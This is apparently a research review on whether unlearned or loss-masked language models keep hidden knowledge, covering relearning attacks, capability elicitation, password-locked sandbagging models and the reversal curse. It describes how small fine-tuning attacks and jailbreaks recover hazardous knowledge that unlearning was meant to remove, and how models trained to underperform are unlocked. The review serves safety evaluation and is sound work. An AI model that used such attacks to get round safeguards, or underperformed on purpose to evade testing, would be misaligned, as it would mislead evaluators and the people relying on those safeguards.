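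Niu and colleagues also trained BAGEL to produce pictures without first reasoning in writing. They had it solve arithmetic prompts in writing, kept 5,000 of the resulting pictures that BAGEL itself judged correct, and fine-tuned it on only the prompts and pictures. Its score on the easiest problems without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29. Much as in rejection sampling, the model generated its own training examples and used its own understanding to select them.

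Knowledge can also fail to transfer in the other direction. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught three models 350 invented facts through pictures only, such as the number on a character's jersey. The best model showed the right fact in 61% of its pictures but gave it in only 20% of its written answers, where guessing would have scored 16%. For numbers, the figures were 88% and 0%. When the researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the characters, two of the three got better on average at answering questions about the rest, mostly on shapes and sizes. Accuracy on numbers and written words stayed at 0%. Arbitrary details were the hardest to transfer, as they are in the reversal curse.

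These barriers are probably lower in a language model, which reads and writes with the same weights and tokens. A loss-masked model has also practised explaining the risky text, and BAGEL improved most when it put its knowledge into words. Testers who ask a loss-masked model for an immediate answer may therefore underestimate what it can write, so they should also test it after letting it reason at length.

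## What do relearning attacks on unlearned models show?

Most unlearned models retain the knowledge they appear to have lost, and a small amount of fine-tuning brings much of it back. Researchers have tested this far more thoroughly than loss masking, so unlearning is the best-documented case of a model retaining knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs. It is an imperfect guide to comprehension-only training, though, because unlearned models, unlike loss-masked ones, were once trained to produce the content.

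### How unlearning methods change a model

The developer starts with a finished model and two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains text it should still handle as well as before.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It minimises log p(x) instead of −log p(x), so each update makes the forget text less probable. Ordinary training raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, and gradient ascent lowers it by the same amount, so its updates grow as the token becomes less likely. The factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and 0.999 for one that has already fallen to 0.001. (In SLUNG's unlikelihood loss the factor is p, so the updates shrink instead.) Gradient ascent therefore tends to ruin the whole model, and developers usually combine it with normal training on the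 retain set, a method called gradient difference.

Preference-style methods borrow from a technique that trains models to prefer good replies to bad ones. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as bad replies, with no good replies to compare them with. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss on a text as

L = −(2/β) · log σ(−β log r)

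where r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), and β is a constant, often 0.1. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). The multiplier starts at 1. By the time the loss on a 50-token text has risen by 1 per token, it is down to 0.013, so NPO slows itself almost to a halt.

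Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, then trains the model to minimise

‖h − c·u‖²

for the hidden state h at every token of the forget text, where c sets the size of the target. All the dangerous text then produces much the same meaningless activation, which leaves the later layers little to work with. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to what they were. Linear probes do badly on RMU models, yet people can still jailbreak those models into answering, as Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out. A low probe score was misleading here too.

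### Telling recovery from new teaching

In a relearning attack, a tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little data and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. The obvious version trains on part of the forget set and counts the training steps until the model's score recovers. Deeb and Roger object that the count means little without a baseline, and that the attack may reteach the model the facts.

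They define removal strictly. If a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from the weights it would have had if the founding year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

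To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them, Deeb and Roger collected sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events. They divided each set into five groups of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. Then they fine-tuned it on four of the groups, 628 facts in all, and tested it on the fifth. Since the model can't infer the fifth group from the other four, doing well on it would mean that those facts had stayed in the weights and that fine-tuning had only made them accessible again.

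The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions. Besides the events, the researchers used categories of questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, from which they had removed overlapping items. They measured

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning) ÷ (original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning)

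For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%. Even when the researchers applied RMU more strongly, until accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, fine-tuning restored much of the model's knowledge of the years.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 65%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is four fifths of the original's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have returned.

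As a control, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random years of birth. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, fine-tuned it on four groups of them, and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. This control serves the same purpose as the never-exposed model, but it was possible only for the invented facts, because Llama 3 had read about the real ones in pretraining. For the real facts, the argument depends on how carefully the researchers chose facts that were independent of each other.

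The one result in favour of unlearning also came from the birthdays. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to what guessing would give, so the model recovered almost nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning can make an unlearning method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues also used fine-tuning to add the facts in their experiment with invented authors, so the same caution applies there.

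The method doesn't work for skills. Practice at some coding tasks helps with all the others, for example, so no one can split coding into independent parts. The tester has to go back to comparing how much training the model needs to regain the skill with how much a model that never had it needs to learn it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, similarly argue that researchers should judge forgetting by how readily a model relearns with a few hints, not only by its current score. In their example, they used three approximate methods to remove one class of images from an image classifier, then allowed small changes to the weights. Two of the three resulting models recovered the class quite differently from a model retrained without it.

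### How small an attack can be

Early tests used small fine-tuning attacks. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports fine-tuning unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 examples. These came from the forget set, the retain set, or Wikipedia articles that had almost no overlap with the hazardous knowledge. If a model regains hazardous knowledge after training on such articles, the knowledge can't have come from them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes nine fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models, which used 64 or 400 examples and between 1 and 50 training steps.

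Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured recovery after fine-tuning on related and unrelated data. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities, fine-tuned it on a tenth of those facts, and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 0% to 68% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% with RMU and 18% with NPO, compared with 92% for the original model. They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on 1,000 unrelated instructions, which raised accuracy to between 14% and 33% for the standard methods. They call this recovery, but they also treat 33% as chance accuracy, so a model that had only started guessing could have scored as high. A Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 64%, which is much harder to explain by guessing.

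In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran the same deliberately small attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. TRIAGE is their system for sorting unlearning methods by how they change a model's internals. They trained each model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30.

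Their other results suggest that this was roughly all the two models had lost. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 55%, to chance, so the original model scored about 56%. RMU reduced accuracy by 48%, or about 27 points. The attack could have taught the models something new, since the documents came from the forget set, but 50 documents are unlikely to answer more than a few of the benchmark's questions.

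Six of the 11 models regained almost nothing, but unlearning had not succeeded in any of them. Three had barely changed and could still answer the questions before the attack, so they had nothing to regain. The other three had collapsed. Gradient ascent, for instance, had multiplied perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text by about 1,000, and a model that damaged fails at nearly everything. A low recovery figure is therefore weak evidence of unlearning unless the model had first lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its other abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one attack strength and expect a stronger attack to recover more from every model.

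### Why the knowledge comes back

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each neuron in the model contributed to a correct answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A positive product means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one less likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive contributions, but unlearning changed them relatively little and increased the negative ones much more. The neurons that supply the fact were mostly intact, but others now cancelled their effect, and later training can easily upset that balance.

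When Yang and colleagues added a penalty on any growth in the negative contributions, the model recovered less. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the facts raised accuracy on the held-out facts to 15% with the penalty, compared with 48% with gradient difference alone.

Xiao and colleagues give a more geometric explanation. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along the minor components.

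Their theory predicts that after T steps of fine-tuning, the attack will have reversed a fraction

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

of the change along a component, where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose 10 steps reverse 90% of the change along one component. If a second component has a hundredth of the variance, 10 steps reverse only 2% of the change there, and reversing 90% takes 1,000 steps. Dominant components represent things that many texts on a subject have in common, so almost any text on the subject trains the model to restore them. Minor components represent what is peculiar to each text, and text about other facts gives little guidance on how to restore those. The formula assumes that training changes the model only slightly, so it is better as an explanation than as a forecast.

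### Methods that slow the attack

If dominant components are easy to restore, unlearning should change other components instead. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, a step they call minor component unlearning (MCU). They tested it with Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts design and up to 100 passes through the fine-tuning facts, a much stronger attack than the one in TRIAGE.

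Their best results build on MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and on CIR, which removes common directions from the weight updates. SAM is an older technique that looks for weights whose loss stays stable under small changes. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions, in per cent:

| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | After | Biology, before attack | After |
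|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | not attacked | 64.0 | not attacked |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

After two of these combinations, the attack recovered very little, and the models kept nearly all of their general knowledge (about 65% on MMLU, the same as the original). In the cybersecurity test, RMU had lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points, yet the attack still recovered most of the knowledge RMU had removed. So the 88% recovery rate from 2024 no longer fairly represents the best unlearning methods.

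These results are promising, but the tests were small, with only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions held out. The defender also had some advantages, since the researchers chose how many components to remove by looking at accuracy after the same attack. SAM did better on cybersecurity, so MCU may not be the main reason for the low figures.

They also attacked the unlearned model by training it to reproduce the original model's activations, which brought the strongest version to 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They describe this attack as strictly stronger, but on cybersecurity it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It also requires access to the original model, and an attacker with that access wouldn't need the unlearned one.

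Neither attack shows what happens when an attacker has a large collection of dangerous text and searches widely for good training settings. Deeb and Roger searched widely when they attacked RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and the model became as accurate on the held-out facts as the original model after fine-tuning. This is a good reason to doubt any claim of resistance based on a few fixed attacks.

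A method can also resist prompting very well but fail against fine-tuning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget text, and stops once the uncertainty reaches 70% of its maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is like choosing at random among about 3,800 of them. Two jailbreak prompts recovered the forgotten answers about TOFU's invented authors at most 2.6% of the time with BLADE, compared with 11–26% with RMU.

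Fine-tuning for one pass through the forget set of 40 to 400 questions and answers then cut BLADE's overall score by 69% on average. This score combines forgetting with general usefulness. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their attack trained the model on the same answers it was tested on, and they ran it only once per setting. A model that had never seen the forget set would also have learned something from this training, so the 69% drop reflects both recovered knowledge and new learning.

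### Does a loss-masked model hide knowledge in the same way?

The case for the analogy is that a model's weights can retain knowledge even after its outputs change. A loss-masked model does learn about the text it reads. If it lacks only the ability to turn that knowledge into output, a little fine-tuning might supply it.

Deeb and Roger built a model with nearly this structure. They taught it made-up birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the upper half, so the lower half still held all the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. So if loss masking suppresses text only near the output, the suppression is probably easy to undo.

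That "if" matters because the birthdays had been training targets. The lower layers had learned to supply a birthday when given a name, and the upper layers only had to pass it on again. An ordinary model likewise learns to produce hazardous facts in pretraining, and the unlearning that follows is brief, usually 500 batches of four texts in TRIAGE. The model already had a complete route from question to answer, and unlearning blocked it somewhere along the way. A loss-masked model was never trained to complete such a route, and for names and dates the reversal curse may mean that it has none.

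The difference should show up in the held-out-facts test. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on some facts brings back others because the unlearning hid them all in much the same way, so undoing it for one group undoes it for the rest. Loss masking doesn't add a shared block like this. If a loss-masked model has to learn the link from each name to its date separately, practice on some names would help little with the held-out ones. For arbitrary details, then, a loss-masked model might score about as low as Deeb and Roger's control, and the 88% recovery rate would not apply to it.

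An experimenter could check this with invented birthdays. During training, the model would read each date with the loss on it masked, and learn to predict text that depends on the date, such as the person's age at some event. The experimenter would then fine-tune the model on some of the dates and ask for the others, and do the same with a model that had never been exposed to the dates. The model would have to write the dates itself, because a comprehension-only model might do well on multiple-choice questions, which Deeb and Roger, Ataee and Triantafillou, and Xiao and colleagues all used, just by recognising the right date.

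The analogy with unlearning is closer for skills such as writing phishing emails, because practice at ordinary persuasive writing already teaches a model most of what it needs. But a model never exposed to phishing emails gets that practice too, so a tester would still need to compare it with one trained to understand them but not write them.

The fact that a model has never shown an ability offers little protection against its doing so later. Some data owners add faint noise to images before publishing them, so that a classifier trained on the images fails to learn to recognize the real objects. Zhang and colleagues found that this protection can also be shallow: small changes to the weights brought out knowledge the classifier had never shown. Classifying images is very different from writing, but in both cases the developer or data owner intervenes during training and may see a low score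 afterward.

A loss-masked model could be easier to retrain than an unlearned one in one respect, because masking makes no change that an attacker has to reverse. In TRIAGE, NPO raised perplexity on the forget text by a factor of about 10³¹, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model has to undo that change. MCU deliberately makes its changes where fine-tuning is slow to reverse them. Any resistance a loss-masked model has to retraining must come from what it never learned.

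## How few examples bring a capability out, and when do they fail?

A few examples can bring out a capability only if most of it is already in the model. Four phishing emails contain about 2,000 tokens, far too few to teach a model English, persuasion and the way banks write to their customers. If a model fine-tuned on those four writes convincing emails about parcels and tax refunds, which none of the four mentions, it must already have had nearly everything it needed. Researchers call this eliciting a capability, as opposed to teaching it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely from training that widens the range of behaviour it can reach. The training method doesn't determine which happens, since fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can also teach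 behaviour the model would not have produced by itself.

If a few examples bring out a capability, that is good evidence that the model already had it. Failure to bring it out is much weaker evidence that it was missing, because a model can store facts that even hundreds of thousands of examples don't bring out.

### Measuring how much the examples added

Counting examples is a crude way to tell eliciting from teaching, because one example may carry far more information than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. With logarithms to base 2, a model's loss on an answer is the number of bits someone would have to send for the model to know that answer. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

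EDL = Σ [ ℓᵢ − L_test ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Each term measures how much harder the model found an example than it would find a similar one after training. The sum estimates how much useful information the model took from the data.

Suppose models A and B both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer. A's loss falls in a straight line to 1 bit over the first 10 examples and then stays there. B's loss also falls to 1 bit, but takes 1,000 examples.

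| Training examples | A: total EDL | A: per example | B: total EDL | B: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 1 | 0.1 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 bits | 0.1 | 10 bits | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.01 | 1,000 bits | 1 |

After 1,000 examples the two models score the same, but B has taken in a hundred times as much information. EDL per example falls for A as the data grow, which is how Donoway and colleagues characterise elicitation. For B it rises at first, which they take as a sign of teaching. They report both patterns in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model multiplication in operator notation beforehand, a related task changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information needed to learn it fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

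*Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, concludes that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes only a single example. In an earlier paper from 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Hardly any skill can be stored in so little space, so the rest must have been in the model already.

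Some of these quick gains may come from learning the format of the answers. Donoway and colleagues warn that format learning produces its own burst early in training, and they recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so testers should keep these fixed when comparing models. A low EDL doesn't show where the capability came from, so testers also need a never-exposed model for comparison.

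### Skills hidden behind a password

To test how well elicitation works, an experimenter needs a model that is known to have a skill but doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, such as the billion-parameter Pythia-1B. The researchers could use the password to check that the skill was there and how good it was. They then tried to restore it without the password by fine-tuning on good answers from another source, such as GPT-4.

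In programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code, training on a single demonstration for many passes often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer gives the model much less evidence than a full worked solution that it should stop imitating a weak model.

Fine-tuning a model on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as one group of mathematical topics, usually restored its performance in the other areas about as much as fine-tuning on demonstrations from all of them. This often worked even when each area had its own password, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. However, demonstrations from an area where the model had never been locked had little effect.

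Poor demonstrations limited how much skill fine-tuning restored. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, many of them wrong, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This requires someone to recognise good answers, but not to write them. It restored most of the skill in programming and code criticism, but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because such a model rarely produces a correct answer to reward.

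Most of these models learned the skill before they learned to hide it, but comprehension-only training restricts a model from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the order matters, using small, 18-million-parameter models that applied chains of simple functions to short lists of digits. Models locked from the beginning of training took 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock as models locked later, but the amount was still small. This setup resembles loss masking more closely than the main experiments do, but even these models practised the full skill whenever the password appeared.

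Later work mostly agrees that fine-tuning is effective at bringing out capabilities locked behind a password. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning worked best of the several methods they compared, examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and steering the model's activations was ineffective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One correct demonstration from the test on which a model was underperforming restored its full performance, and this held for every locked model. Demonstrations from tests on which the models were not underperforming did not restore it. A single demonstration also sometimes improved models that had no locked capabilities, so a jump in the score after one example doesn't prove that anyone had locked the skill.

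Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that, because they specially trained the strong behaviour, it may have remained unusually easy to elicit even without the password. A loss-masked model is never trained to produce the masked behaviour under any condition, so the single demonstration that unlocked the password-locked models is probably the minimum an attacker would need.

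### Facts that fine-tuning could not reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the best evidence that fine-tuning can fail to bring out what a model has stored. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 question-answer pairs covering half of the people. They tested it on the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who appeared in none of the fine-tuning questions.

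When each person had only one biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Yet it answered very few of the test questions correctly. How well it did depended on how many different ways the pretraining text had stated the facts:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the untested half |
|---|---|
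| One, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different words, same order | 41% |
| Five in the same words, different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and orders | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% came largely from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time because they always followed the name directly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, failed in the same way, and so did every fine-tuning setting tested.

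The researchers used two kinds of nearly linear probe to find where the model stored the facts. One kind read the model's last layer at different points in a biography. With a single biography per person, this probe identified the employer 99.5% of the time at the word just before the employer, but no more than about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding combination of birth date, city and university, so the name alone was not enough. With five varied biographies per person, the probe identified the employer 99.9% of the time before the biography had stated any facts. The other kind of probe read only the person's name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions. A low probe score is ambiguous by itself, but here fine-tuning also failed, and the low score had a clear explanation.

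To test whether the order of the sentences is a problem only for a model that reads from left to right, Allen-Zhu and Li changed the model to read in both directions and trained it to fill in hidden words, as BERT does. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other facts, however varied the biographies were. If the text says "Bellevue, WA" and one word is hidden, the other is the best clue to it, so the model links the city to the state and stores little under the person's name. Like DeBERTa's weak trivia scores, this result suggests that a loss-masked model may learn to use a visible fact without learning to recall it.

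Two further results make this failure less reassuring for a developer. When the researchers included questions about half of the people in pretraining, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. They also added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The celebrities' biographies evidently taught the model to store such facts under people's names, while adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not. A model trained on the web reads many varied accounts of well-known people, diseases and chemicals, so it may store facts about obscure ones in a more accessible form than the model trained on single biographies did.

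The facts were also still in the weights, and a user could probably extract them another way. The model could continue a memorised biography from its opening words, so the user could have it recite the text and find the employer there. This method wouldn't work on a comprehension-only model, because it never learned to recite the masked text.

### Facts in only one direction

The reversal curse is a more persistent failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each paraphrased 30 times. When the training text put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could give the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training text put the name first, accuracy on the same task was 0%.

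As far as the researchers could detect, the correct name was no more likely than the name of another invented celebrity. This is worse for an attacker than low accuracy, because there is no weak tendency for sampling or reinforcement learning to amplify. Seeing other facts in both orders didn't help the model, and larger data sets and different models gave the same result. However, a model can easily reverse a fact that it reads in its prompt.

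Something similar seems to happen with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when it was given those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem, mostly by making the model practise the missing direction:

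- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.
- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama then raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.
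- *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) analyses why models that fill in hidden words in any position suffer less from the curse.
- *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success in ordinary left-to-right models just by adding regularising examples to the training data.

The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) show what at least two of the remedies depend on. They trained models on facts of the form "A relates to B" and asked for A given B. Models given ordinary next-token training scored near 0%, even though most of the other facts appeared in both directions. On invented celebrities, a BERT model scored 86.4%. A left-to-right model scored 45.0% when it had to predict the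 complete sentence after reading a copy with parts hidden.

They then repeated the training without ever hiding A. Accuracy fell to 0% with both methods on all three data sets where they could run the test. The left-to-right model was still trained to write A, but it could always copy A from the sentence it had just read. So the model needed training in working out the name from the description, not just in writing it.

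This is the closest published parallel to loss masking on a fact. If a developer masks a chemical's name wherever it occurs in a dangerous context, the model may learn to write the name from harmless text but still be unable to supply it when given the dangerous use. The parallel is limited because the facts were short and invented, and Coda-Forno and colleagues didn't test how much fine-tuning would have supplied the missing direction. They did find that the models that succeeded seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. If so, an attacker would have to teach a loss-masked model many of the missing links one by one.

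### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Models trained in the ordinary way also recognise some answers that they practically never produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on subjects such as the author of a book or the maker of a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They scored a model's knowledge of a fact as

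K = (pairs ranked correctly) ÷ (all pairs)

where each pair consists of one right answer and one wrong answer. They calculated K from what the model showed outwardly, such as the probability of writing each answer, and again from a linear probe on its activations. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best outward score, though the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

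On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't given it once in 1,000 attempts. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in each one, so the model was more than 8 bits short of giving it reliably. This also limits what an attacker can do with a recogniser, which can only select from answers the model produces. Selecting the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

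The 9% probably somewhat overestimates how often a model knows an answer it never gives. If the samples contain only a few distinct wrong answers, even scoring answers at random will sometimes put the right one first. The probe also learned from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models to give the hidden answers, so their results show that repeated sampling fails but don't show that fine-tuning would.

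Letting a model reason first helps here too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the frontier ones had stored nearly all the facts in the test. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues found that many failures happen at the very start of an answer. They gave 16 open models (270 million to 72 billion parameters) the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens.

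A correct answer could still be a guess, because the token gives part of it away. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. To test for this, the researchers paired questions of the same type and gave each model both the right first token and the first token of the other question's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned both tokens about the same probability and the right one was not among its leading candidates. The four models they tested continued the right start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The preference is real but modest, so some of the corrected errors were probably lucky guesses.

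The models' reasoning provides similar evidence. In 16 reasoned attempts at each question, Llama 3.1 8B found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first token corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. It could therefore find most of the corrected answers by reasoning, but also many of the others.

An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't supply its first token. Llama 3.1 8B gained very little from trying 36 possible first characters and choosing by its own confidence, because it was usually more confident in its own wrong start. An expert who knows part of a procedure could give more useful cues, so a tester shouldn't assume that every user knows none of the answer.

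### Which pattern should a comprehension-only model follow?

The number of examples needed depends on what the developer masks. For abuse and phishing, a few good demonstrations should bring out most of a comprehension-only model's skill, much as they do with the password-locked models. But a model that never saw such text may need only a few more, in which case neither masking the text nor removing it gives much protection.

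The experiments with facts are a better guide for names, quantities and other arbitrary details, and a comprehension-only model should do even worse than the models in those experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had trained on predicting every fact in the biographies but still couldn't answer questions about them. The models in *Inside-Out* and in Sok and colleagues' experiments had also trained normally on whatever text taught them the answers. A loss-masked model gets no such training on the masked text. Giving it the first token of a masked name might not help much, because it hasn't learned to predict the second token from the first in that context.

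A long technical procedure contains both steps that follow from general knowledge and unusual details that don't. A little fine-tuning would probably restore the layout, the tone and the steps that follow from general knowledge, but leave the unusual details wrong. A tester who scored only overall quality could mistake this for full recovery, so it would be better to score the critical details separately.

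These predictions are inferences, because none of these experiments masked the loss on risky text during pretraining and then tried to elicit such text. The password-locked models had been trained in the skills they hid, and Coda-Forno and colleagues worked with short, artificial facts. A large model trained on the web also sees much more varied text and can infer facts that it fails to recall directly. If unmasked pages repeat a masked detail in several wordings, the model is training on the kind of text that raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

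## Does a loss-masked model resist fine-tuning as well as one that never saw the text?

In the only direct comparison so far, the loss-masked model resisted fine-tuning less well than the one that never saw the text. Rathi and Radford pretrained some models with the loss on medical text masked and others with the medical words removed. At the largest size, the masked model needed less than a quarter as much fine-tuning as the model trained without those words to match a normally trained one. Masking still resisted fine-tuning better than dropping medical documents from the data, which is simpler and more common. But the researchers measured recovery as loss on medical papers, which is an imperfect guide to what a model knows, and their largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters.

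### Withholding medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages, giving larger models more text. They wanted to withhold medicine but keep related subjects, especially biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology as medical, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics.

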